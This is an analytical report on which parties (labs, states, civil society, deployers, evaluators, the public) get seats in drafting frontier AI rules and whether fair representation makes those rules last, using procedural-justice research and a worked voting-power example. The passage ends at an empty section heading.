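# Who gets a seat in drafting frontier AI rules, and whether it makes the rules last

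## What a seat is, and what it means for a rule to last

Frontier AI rules are the laws, treaties, codes, standards and pledges aimed at companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field call these companies labs, and the term in EU law is providers. Governments, labs, civil society groups and independent experts all help write the rules, but the mix varies widely. Researchers who study peace and trade talks have long asked whether an agreement lasts longer when the groups it affects had a fair part in making it. The same question applies to frontier AI rules, most of which are only a few years old.

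Two examples differ widely in who took part. In July 2025 the EU completed a voluntary code that helps labs comply with the AI Act, its main AI law. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short list of voluntary safety steps. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The signing followed a "private luncheon", according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

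Most of the thousand people in the European process could only comment on a text that others wrote and a third group approved, so it would be misleading to count a thousand seats there against seven in Washington.

### Levels of participation and stages of drafting

Participation has four levels. A decision seat gives its holder a say in the final decision, and a drafting seat lets its holder help write the text. An observer seat lets its holder attend without a say. Consultation is the chance to comment. The value of each level depends on the stage the rule has reached.

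Before any drafting, someone has to decide that there will be a rule and what it will cover. Formal seats hardly exist at this point, so influence depends on access to the people who will later decide. Governments usually set the agenda themselves. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed international AI talks up to mid-2025 and found that Japan, Italy and Canada each moved AI up the G7's agenda while holding the presidency. Company leaders can also set the agenda. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the White House accord to an idea that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner the week before.

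The next choice is whom to invite. Druckman and Wagner (2016), in *Justice and Negotiation*, a review of research on fairness in bargaining, place this choice in a "prenegotiation" stage. They argue that a broad idea of who belongs to the group encourages the parties to follow fair procedures later. For the EU code, the Commission's AI Office published an open call in July 2024 and admitted the eligible respondents, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For the accord, the White House chose whom to invite to lunch. In both cases, the body that controlled the invitations also had a say at the end.

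A drafting seat matters most while the text is being written. Everyone who comes later has to argue from the drafter's text, and changing a sentence takes more effort than leaving it alone. The AI Office gave the drafting to chairs and vice-chairs whom it picked from independent experts. In Washington, Zuckerberg circulated the draft before the lunch, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape it, according to the accounts Stan (2026) collects in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. A drafting seat can also end before the text is final. When the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, prepared its 2019 recommendation on AI, an expert group that included industry, trade unions and civil society drafted an input document. Government bodies then reworked it and adopted the result, Natorski writes.

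Consultation influences the rules almost only through the comment rounds. Participants in the EU process could speak in working groups or send written comments within two weeks. Labs also had their own workshops with the chairs. By the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations as well, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Drafters don't have to accept any comment, and the timing of consultation further limits its influence. Natorski finds that in most international AI talks, consultation is informal and happens early, before governments negotiate among themselves. During work on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology, outsiders received updates and exchanged views on drafts, while states kept negotiating amendments until the day of approval.

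Holders of decision seats make the final decision. For the EU code, these are public bodies. The AI Office and a board of member states assess the text, and the Commission may then approve it. An observer cannot vote at this stage but can see who concedes what and tell the public. That makes the observer seat valuable but also easy to take away. When the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, negotiated its AI convention, states excluded observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States, which did not want to disclose the states' positions.

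When a rule is voluntary, signing it is separate from deciding what it says. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign the White House accord, and they did not need a decision seat to refuse. A lab that had only commented on the EU code could also refuse to sign it. A civil society group does not sign either document, so it has no signature to withhold.

Revision deserves more attention than it gets, because a rule can lose or gain content after the public has stopped looking. On 3 December 2026, the administration's AI task force and the six signatory companies met and agreed dates for steps that the accord had left undated, including hiring an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A group that commented on the first version of a rule may have no part in revising it.

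### Fair process and fair terms

Researchers on negotiation distinguish procedural justice, the fairness of the process, from distributive justice, the fairness of the terms. Having a seat is only one part of procedural justice. *What is Procedural Justice*, a study of how citizens judge legal authorities, found that seven things independently shaped whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly, including honesty and the opportunity for representation.

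A process can include one part of fairness, such as representation, without another, such as transparency. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described leading labs meeting officials at the White House in August 2026 over the regulation of frontier models, while the government kept its rulebook from the public. The labs had a form of representation, but outsiders couldn't see the rules. In September, a coalition urged the administration to share the framework with policymakers (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

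Druckman and Wagner use four principles for each kind of justice. Druckman and Albin had earlier applied the same four distributive principles to the texts of peace agreements.

| Principle | What it requires | Example from AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fair representation (process) | Affected groups are present, or someone speaks for them | Labs, smaller firms, rightsholders, academics and civil society groups took part in the EU code's drafting rounds |
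| Fair treatment and fair play (process) | Those present get a fair hearing under the same rules | The EU chairs' separate workshops for labs put this principle in question |
| Transparency (process) | Parties can see the proposals and how decisions come about | A coalition asked the White House to release its framework for frontier models |
| Voluntary agreement (process) | Parties accept the result without coercion and can refuse it | Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the White House accord |
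| Equality (terms) | Each party gets the same benefits or burdens | All six signatory companies took on the same four steps |
| Proportionality (terms) | Shares match what a party contributes or, for burdens, the risk it creates | The AI Act puts extra duties on labs whose models may carry systemic risks |
| Compensation (terms) | Those who bear a cost get something in return | Trump said executives would fund schools or cut energy costs near data centres, AP reports |
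| Need (terms) | Those with the least get the most help | Natorski counts around 100 states in a group on AI capacity-building that accompanies a Chinese initiative |

Meeting one principle can sometimes make up for violating another. If a few parties strike a deal in secret, they violate transparency and representation, but putting the deal to all the parties for ratification restores voluntary agreement. Druckman and Wagner consider this a real remedy and note that secret talks are often quicker. Whether it works for AI rules depends on who counts as a party. Ratification by the six companies would not make up for excluding a union or an author from the vote.

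When a rule that came out of a fair process lasts, it is hard to tell whether the fair process or fair terms made it last, because the two kinds of justice tend to occur together. A meta-analysis of 63 studies that Druckman and Wagner cite found an average correlation of 0.64 between them.

### Five measures of durability

In an earlier study of 11 agreements between governments, Druckman and Wagner measured durability as the number of years an agreement stayed in force. That measure suits historical treaties, but it is of little use for rules that are one or two years old, or for pledges that no one ever formally ends. Five measures that can each be checked give a fuller picture.

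1. The rule is still in force. No legislature has repealed it, no court has struck it down, and its sponsors have not let it lapse.
2. Its parties are still in. Argentina and Costa Rica took part in a first Latin American ministerial summit on AI ethics in 2023, for example, but were absent from the working arrangements that followed the second.
3. The parties meet their obligations. This is the hardest to check, because much of the evidence sits inside the labs.
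4. The content has not become weaker or later. Comparing successive texts and start dates will usually settle this.
5. No other instrument has replaced the rule.

A rule can do well on some of these and badly on others, and vagueness helps especially with the first two. The accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and its text doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". A company has little reason to leave such a pledge and would find it hard to break, so the pledge's survival is weak evidence that the drafting went well. A demanding rule runs more risk of defection, delay and lawsuits because companies have to do something to comply.

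Membership figures can mislead too. The Global Partnership on AI, a forum that 14 states and the EU launched in 2020, looks successful on the second measure because it grew to 29 members, but Natorski describes its budget as uncertain and its mandate as unclear. In 2024 its members decided to tie it more closely to the OECD. Support for the AI summit declarations also grew, from 28 participants at Bletchley in 2023 to more than 60 countries in Paris in 2025, but the United States and Britain supported the first declaration and refused the second. For a rule on frontier models, losing the United States probably matters more than gaining thirty countries without a frontier lab.

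Replacement is the measure that needs the most care. The EU code is meant to be temporary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that labs can use it to show compliance until European technical standards arrive, in August 2027 or later. If those standards keep the code's main duties, it will have done its job by the time it ends. The same would be true of the accord if its steps became law, which its signatories wrote may eventually make sense. Replacement should therefore be judged by whether the obligations carry over into the new instrument, and at what strength.

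A rule may also need amending to keep serving its purpose, because the technology moves quickly. If it names a particular test or amount of computing power, it can become ineffective within a few years as developers find other routes to the same capability. This report therefore counts an amendment against a rule's durability if it removes or delays a duty, but not if it updates a technical detail or tightens a duty. Some cases will stay arguable, such as a delay that regulators defend as time to finish the standards labs would need to comply.

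A rule can stay in force for decades without being effective, that is, without reducing the harm it addresses. Peace researchers make a similar distinction. Druckman and Wagner (2019), in *Justice Matters*, assessed the stability of fifty peace agreements separately from the durability of the peace that followed. In a smaller study of 16 agreements, Wagner and Druckman found that economic stability was not among the benefits. The AI equivalent would be a code that every lab signs and follows while serious incidents continue at the same rate.

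A rule can last without being legitimate. A rule is legitimate if the people it binds and affects believe its makers had the right to make it. Druckman and Wagner list the North American Free Trade Agreement among agreements that favour only a few of the negotiating parties, yet it stayed in force from 1994 to 2020. Legitimacy may well be a cause of durability, so it cannot be part of the definition. If it were, the claim that fair processes produce lasting rules would be true by definition, whatever the cases showed.

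### Three positions

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about what makes a rule last. Some credit fair representation, because groups that had a real part in the drafting accept the result and defend it. Others hold that rules last when the parties able to break them agree to them, regardless of who else took part in the drafting. A more suspicious view is that a seat without power protects the strongest parties, because it makes their rule look agreed upon while changing little of its content.

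## What labs, states, civil society and others can do, and whom they answer to

Which of the three positions is right depends partly on what each party can do about a rule it dislikes. A lab can refuse to sign it or withhold information the drafters need. A rights group can complain in public. A party's leverage is its ability to change the outcome by refusing, leaving, withholding something or making things harder for the others. Leverage depends on the party's walk-away alternative, which is what it gets without an agreement. A party that would do well without a deal can hold out for better terms.

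Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a right to hold someone to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them and penalise them if they have not. It works after the fact, although the prospect of a penalty can deter people beforehand. A veto works before the decision, so Grant and Keohane class it as a check on power rather than a form of accountability. By their definition, a group with a decision seat can block a rule but gains no right to penalise a lab that later breaks one.

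People also disagree about who should have that right. The "delegation" model gives it to those who granted the powerful their power, and the "participation" model gives it to those whom the powerful affect. Grant and Keohane illustrate the difference with the World Bank. The Bank's officials answer to the states that empowered them, and think campaign groups answer to nobody. Campaigners reply that the Bank is unaccountable because it does not answer to the people its policies affect. A lab's executives, who answer to a board and investors, can disagree with someone who fears losing a job to AI about whether the lab is accountable, because each is using a different model.

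Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms. The first four in the table rely mostly on delegation and the last three on participation.

| Mechanism | Who can penalise | Penalty | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within an organisation | Lost career prospects | A lab's board dismisses an executive |
| Supervisory | An organisation that oversees another | Limits on action, loss of office | Member states oversee the European Commission |
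| Fiscal | Funders | Budget cuts | A donor stops funding a campaign group |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from narrower authority to criminal penalties | A court strikes down a government order against a lab |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Costlier capital, lost sales | A bank moves to another lab's model |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Lost cooperation | Governments stop sharing test results with one that leaks them |
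| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Lost prestige | An evaluator publicly faults a lab's risk report |

Grant and Keohane left elections out of the list because global institutions do not face voters. That is a large omission for AI, since elected politicians write most of the binding rules.

### Labs

A lab's most distinctive source of leverage is its knowledge of its own models. Regulators need to know what a model can do to write a sensible rule about it, and the company holds most of the evidence. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR received about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its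 models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Readers had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to achieve it and make the risks worse. The argument is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it without seeing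 the redacted material.

Companies don't have to redact this much. Earlier in 2026 METR studied the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the cases it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November study was probably redacted more heavily because it dealt with the methods that give a lab its lead.

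Labs also have unusual access to decision-makers. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke at the UN Security Council on 23 September and attended a White House lunch six days later. OpenAI sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, to the UN meeting and its president, Greg Brockman, to the lunch. On the day of the lunch, President Trump said that AI leaders "have to self-police" (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026). Like other large companies, labs can also lobby lawmakers and fund political campaigns, and few of the other parties can match their money.

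If talks on a new rule fail, a lab can usually keep building and selling models under existing law. It may not need government customers. The Pentagon had barred Anthropic from military contracts, but the company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

A lab that wants to slow down needs a rule that also binds its rivals, because if it slowed down alone it could lose customers and researchers to them. On 12 September Amodei urged the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Some people doubt that competition constrains labs this much. At the Security Council, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that the race comes from the companies' own choices, and Altman said that OpenAI had already slowed some work and could do so again. If Bengio and Altman are right,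 labs need a common rule less than the labs themselves suggest.

According to Grant and Keohane, the market and reputation are the main constraints on companies that operate across borders. Shareholders have power over managers, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect them to object when the firm profits at outsiders' expense. The companies that signed the White House accord aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The same doubt applies to boards, because even a committee with independent members is part of the company.

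Some companies see benefits in stronger oversight. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) drew on a survey of 32 private-sector actors. The most common view among them was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for both their own organisations and the public. The centre acknowledges that the sample is too small to represent the private sector as a whole. Firms that chose to respond may also be more supportive of AI governance than those that did not.

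### The United States and China

A government can pass laws governing the labs in its country, buy from them and stop others from buying from them. The United States used this last power against Anthropic. In February 2026 the company refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to drop its limits on the use of Claude models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it bar its contractors from using the company's products.

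Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was invalid under the law behind it and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements on AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. But the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

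The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the decision lets the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

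Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company did not lose its access, since Amodei was at the White House four days after the appeals court ruled. The dispute shows how hard it can be to tell accountability from coercion. Grant and Keohane use "accountability" only for penalties under standards that both sides recognise as legitimate. The Washington court accepted that the government had applied a security law, while the California court viewed the exclusion as punishment for speech. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws.

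The United States is also well placed to walk away from international talks, because it can regulate its own labs without a treaty. Its representative told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift into global governance and that each country should legislate for its own citizens. American courts, voters and interest groups can hold the government to account. Foreigners can do little beyond applying peer pressure and damaging its reputation, which Grant and Keohane found weak against a powerful state whose own public does not mind foreign criticism.

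China also hosts frontier labs and can regulate them without anyone else's agreement. Its companies and state institutes describe the problem together, which is a way to influence later rules. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from a Beijing-based organisation, lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and state research bodies, as well as foreign academics. It assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in verification or accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report states that it represents no country's position, but its list of priorities could shape what negotiators discuss.

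Chinese voters cannot remove their government in a competitive national election. Grant and Keohane consider autocracies hardest to hold to account when they fund themselves and depend little on other countries. China depends on other countries a good deal, including for advanced chips, which gives those countries some influence over it. But much of that influence is bargaining power, which gives nobody a recognised right to judge what China does.

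### Other states and the EU

States without leading labs can set conditions for selling AI in their markets, and the EU's market is large enough for labs to care. A state may also have leverage because it hosts a supplier that everyone needs. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML. A new American measure to restrict China's access to chips, which Amodei has backed, faces opposition there, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

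Another source of leverage is the power to call a meeting. France held the presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 and invited four people to open the session of 23 September: Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The Council heard them as experts and gave them no part in its decisions, according to FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table*. None of the four came from a Chinese lab, a supplier of computing power, a civil society organisation or Mistral, France's own developer of large models. The EU did not speak as an institution, which was normal for a council of states, but this meant that nobody could, on the EU's behalf, compare the labs' proposals with the duties in its existing law on these models.

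Britain relies on the same power because it cannot match the United States or China in computing power or number of developers. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace to executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. One principle is that developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, so the event brought the executives together but committed no one to much. The British government hopes to do more during its coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies by building a coalition of willing states.

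If global talks fail, the EU can fall back on its own law. A poor country with a small market has a much worse alternative, because it will use models that others design under rules that others write. The Democratic Republic of Congo's representative objected to this at the Security Council. Pakistan worried that a slowdown proposed by the labs could become a new way to control who gets access to AI.

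Democratic governments in this group answer to their voters, and most need other states' cooperation too much to ignore criticism from abroad. The poorest may also have to answer to lenders and aid donors. Grant and Keohane count the European Commission among the most accountable bodies in world politics, because state officials supervise these bodies closely. The public plays a much smaller part in supervising them.

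### Civil society groups

Campaign groups, unions and charities can publish information, change public opinion and sometimes sue. The coalition that asked the White House in September 2026 to release its framework for frontier models relied on publicity and could not force an answer. Such groups can also be useful to companies. Keohane (2008) argues in *Complex accountability and power in global governance* that firms need institutional links with advocacy groups to learn of new demands in time to respond.

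A group that walks out of talks usually returns to the situation it was complaining about. Its departure may embarrass the organisers, especially if they had advertised its presence, but the group can no longer see the drafts. Organisers who know that leaving is a weak alternative can ignore a good deal of criticism.

The question of who chose a participant also applies to civil society. Activists typically start these groups themselves, so no wider public has given them power or can take it away. Grant and Keohane found that few had clear procedures for answering to anyone except members and financial contributors. A group with a few large donors may depend heavily on their approval. A union with elected officers has a better claim to speak for its members than a think tank has to speak for "the public". Organisers could reasonably ask every group who funds it and how it decides its positions,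 and publish the answers.

Groups can also make mistakes that harm others. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation that Shell wanted to sink in the deep Atlantic, held 5,000 tons of oil. Greenpeace later admitted it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figure. This peer accountability came after Greenpeace's campaign had badly hurt Shell's reputation.

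None of this makes civil society worse than the other parties. Grant and Keohane cite a 2003 One World Trust comparison that rated seven campaign and aid organisations, six firms and five international organisations on eight criteria. It found no significant difference in overall accountability between the three types, though the sample was small. Most civil society groups also lack money and force, so they can do less harm when nobody checks them.

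### Businesses that use AI

Companies that buy AI models have begun to ask for their own seat. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. Mills (2026) reports in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* that they complain AI policy talks have ignored corporate America. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, pointed out that labs have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use the model. He also worried about a "kill switch", because shutting down a model after an incident could endanger companies that have built it into critical systems.

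The first complaint identifies a real gap, which drafters could easily miss without a deployer among them. The second complaint could bring deployers into conflict with everyone else, because a slower shutdown protects a bank's operations but leaves a dangerous model running for longer. Government orders can disrupt operations in a similar way, as contractors that relied on Claude learned from the Pentagon dispute.

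These businesses have leverage because they pay the labs and know how models fail in practice. If they can't agree with a lab, they can buy from another or delay adoption, but these options get worse as they build more work around one model. They answer to shareholders, customers and the regulators of their own industries. Grant and Keohane expect consumer brands to be more sensitive to public criticism than anonymous firms, so an airline may have more to fear than an aircraft engine maker from a bad incident.

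It is less clear who speaks for this group. In August, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was already recruiting banks and technology firms for another coalition on AI risk, according to InvestmentNews' *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (2026). ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Launch AI Integrators Council to Guide AI Policy* describes a third body, formed by eight technology companies that put AI into their products. Dentists and small manufacturers who use AI did not choose any of these bodies to represent them.

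### Independent scientists and evaluators

Scientists and evaluators have influence when others trust them to report what they find. Bengio used that trust at the Security Council to call for independent evaluations, permits for the most advanced systems and legal liability for developers. METR used it to contradict a lab in public, writing in May that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey it cited was too small and too poorly framed to provide much evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026).

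In November METR went further, because it had access to the private version of Anthropic's next risk report and could compare it with the public one. It concluded that the public version understated how much AI research was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

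Outside evaluators are also vulnerable because they depend on labs for access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on pilot risk assessments and, according to METR, have also provided model access and tokens, the units in which labs meter use. An evaluator that withdraws keeps its reputation but can no longer see the evidence. METR partly protected itself by securing the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

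Donors and fellow researchers can hold an evaluator to account, but redactions keep researchers from seeing the evidence they need to do so. The White House accord requires labs to hire auditors, but a lab can replace the auditor that examines it. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that outside evaluators get access comparable to a food inspector's. A food inspector works for a public authority that can close the factory, but the proposal doesn't specify who would appoint the evaluators or enforce their findings.

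### The unorganised public

Most people affected by AI don't belong to any organisation that takes part in drafting the rules. They can vote and choose what to buy, and politicians and companies watch both. Mills reports that the American elections of November 2026 made public scepticism about AI clearer, and the Deployer Council responded by planning to make a better case for AI's benefits. Grant and Keohane call elections the main way ordinary people affect policy.

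A vote covers many issues at once, so a winning candidate learns little from it about what an audit rule should require. Someone in Kinshasa also has no vote on American AI law, and Grant and Keohane warn that a government's responsiveness to its own citizens can work against foreigners.

The public has almost no way to opt out of frontier AI. A person can refuse to use a chatbot but can't avoid a cyberattack or an employer's decision to automate. The public also isn't organised, so it has no representative who must report back to it. Governments, campaigners and companies can all claim to speak for it, but only an elected government has to face voters afterwards.

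### What a veto is worth

In 1954, the economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure formal power when a decision follows a fixed voting rule. In their method, the parties agree to a proposal one at a time, and the party whose agreement turns a losing group into a winning one is pivotal. A party's power is the share of all possible orderings in which it is pivotal.

The following example is hypothetical. A rule needs the agreement of one state (S) and at least two of three labs (A, B and C). Two NGOs attend without a veto. The state and labs can line up in 24 different orders, and the bold letter marks the pivotal party in each.

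| Place of the state | Orderings |
|---|---|
| First | SA**B**C, SA**C**B, SB**A**C, SB**C**A, SC**A**B, SC**B**A |
| Second | AS**B**C, AS**C**B, BS**A**C, BS**C**A, CS**A**B, CS**B**A |
| Third | AB**S**C, BA**S**C, AC**S**B, CA**S**B, BC**S**A, CB**S**A |
| Last | ABC**S**, ACB**S**, BAC**S**, BCA**S**, CAB**S**, CBA**S** |

The state is pivotal in 12 of the 24 orderings, so its power is 1/2. Each lab is pivotal in 4 orderings, so its power is 1/6. Adding the two NGOs raises the number of orderings to 720 but changes none of these shares, because an NGO's agreement never turns a losing group into a winning one. For the same reason, the NGOs' power is 0 however many of them there are.

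If a single civil society seat with a veto replaces the NGOs, a rule needs the support of the state, that seat and two of the three labs. There are 120 possible orderings of these five parties.

| Last in line | Number of orderings | Pivotal party |
|---|---|---|
| One of the labs | 72 | The party in fourth place: the state in 18, the civil society seat in 18, a lab in 36 |
| The state | 24 | The state |
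| The civil society seat | 24 | The civil society seat |

The state is pivotal in 18 + 24 = 42 of the 120 orderings, so its power is 7/20. The civil society seat has the same power. The three labs share the remaining 36 orderings equally, so each has 12/120, or 1/10. One seat with a veto therefore has more formal power than all three labs together, which have 3/10. Whoever appoints the holder of the civil society seat would matter as much as whoever governs the state.

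The veto also makes agreement harder. If each party independently had an even chance of accepting a proposal, the veto would reduce the chance of it passing from one in four to one in eight.

The index treats every ordering as equally likely, although labs with similar interests would probably often take the same side. It also leaves out persuasion, publicity and information. An NGO with a power of 0 might convince the state to change the text, or embarrass a lab into accepting it. A lab with a power of 1/10 might be the only party that knows whether the proposed test would detect a dangerous model.

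## The case that fair representation makes rules last

Supporters of fair representation expect groups affected by a rule to accept it more readily, and keep to it for longer, if they had a fair part in making it, even when they wanted a different rule. The idea goes back to *Procedural Justice*, a 1975 book by the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker. According to *Just Negotiation* (Hollander-Blumoff 2010), Thibaut and Walker found that people were more satisfied with a way of resolving disputes when they thought it was fair, whether or not the outcome favoured them.

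Thibaut and Walker distinguished decision control, which is a say in the outcome, from process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker considers. In the drafting of AI rules, a decision seat provides decision control and consultation provides some process control. Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and compare ways of settling them. According to MacCoun's (2005) research review, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a strong majority thought it fairest for a third party to decide after hearing an advocate for each side, so they were willing to give up the decision if they could make their case.

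In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal extended the idea from disputes to the allocation of resources. According to *Organizational Justice*, he argued that people consider a procedure fair if it is consistent, unbiased, accurate, open to correction and ethical. His list also included representativeness, the rule closest to fair representation, which means that the procedure should reflect the concerns of the groups it affects.

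### Voice and standing

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) tested whether people value a chance to speak even when it comes too late to affect a decision. The experimenters gave students a task and a performance goal. Some students could comment before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Thibaut and Walker thought that people want a voice because it helps them get fair outcomes, but that doesn't explain why speaking afterwards made a difference, since the goal was already set.

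A comment period could make a process feel fairer even if the drafters have already settled the text, which is why critics worry about empty consultation.

In a 1988 book, the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler explained the value of voice differently, arguing that people look to a procedure for signs of how their group regards them. Respectful treatment shows them that they have standing in the group, which matters to them apart from the result. A union might value an invitation to help draft an AI rule partly because it shows that the organisers take its members seriously. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) later studied disputes without a third-party decision-maker. Hollander-Blumoff reports that voice affected people's judgments of fairness there too, but largely through concerns such as respect and neutrality.

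People act on these preferences when money is at stake. In the 1980s New Jersey made non-binding arbitration compulsory for car accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to save court time. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because many parties preferred a hearing. In surveys, the parties rated telling their side of the story above winning or keeping costs down.

Perceived fairness also predicted whether people accepted the result. Lind and three colleagues studied compulsory arbitration in federal courts in nine states, where either side could reject the award and go to trial. Perceived fairness had a standardised coefficient of 0.47, against 0.20 for the size of the award. These coefficients estimate how much acceptance changes with one factor while the other stays the same.

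MacCoun also describes two limits that matter for AI. Fair process has less effect on people who identify strongly with a smaller group and weakly with the larger one that includes it. A Californian lab and a Chinese ministry may hardly see themselves as one group, so respectful treatment in shared talks may do little to make either accept an unwelcome rule. Fair process also matters less to people with strong moral convictions about the outcome. Someone who believes that nobody should build superintelligence will probably not accept a rule permitting it just because the drafters gave them a fair hearing.

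### Information, defence and attack

Affected groups also know things that drafters don't. In *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance*, a March 2026 newspaper column, Upreti argues that users, civil society groups and independent researchers can detect harms that developers overlook. Upreti expects this to help most with bias that involves languages, cultural groups or local traditions. The Deployer Council's complaint about incident reporting is another example. A rule that deals with such problems from the start should need fewer changes later. However, drafters could get some of this information from interviews or incident reports without giving anyone a seat.

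Groups that help make a rule may later defend it. The peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources expects civil society groups that take part in peace talks to champion the deal and hold its signatories to account. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* similarly argues that public participation in AI governance wins local allies for reform, and that leaving the public out risks a backlash. A group that helped write an audit requirement knows why each clause is there, so it can quickly spot an amendment that would make the audit useless. The group still needs staff and money to keep watching after the drafting ends.

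Groups excluded from drafting a rule have a reason to attack it. The best evidence comes from workplace dismissals. Lind, Greenberg, Scott and Welchans interviewed 996 workers who had lost their jobs and asked whether they had filed a claim for wrongful termination. How fairly workers felt they were treated during the dismissal predicted claims better than how much money they expected to win. Follow-up interviews four months later suggested that bad treatment led to the lawsuits, rather than the lawsuits making people remember their treatment as worse. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment could have saved employers $13,200 per dismissal.

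The finding suggests that drafters of AI rules could avoid some lawsuits by treating opponents decently. But unlike dismissed workers, many of the groups that drafters leave out have no legal claim to bring, and they have little money to campaign against a rule, so their resentment may have no consequences for the drafters.

### Negotiating over a swimming pool

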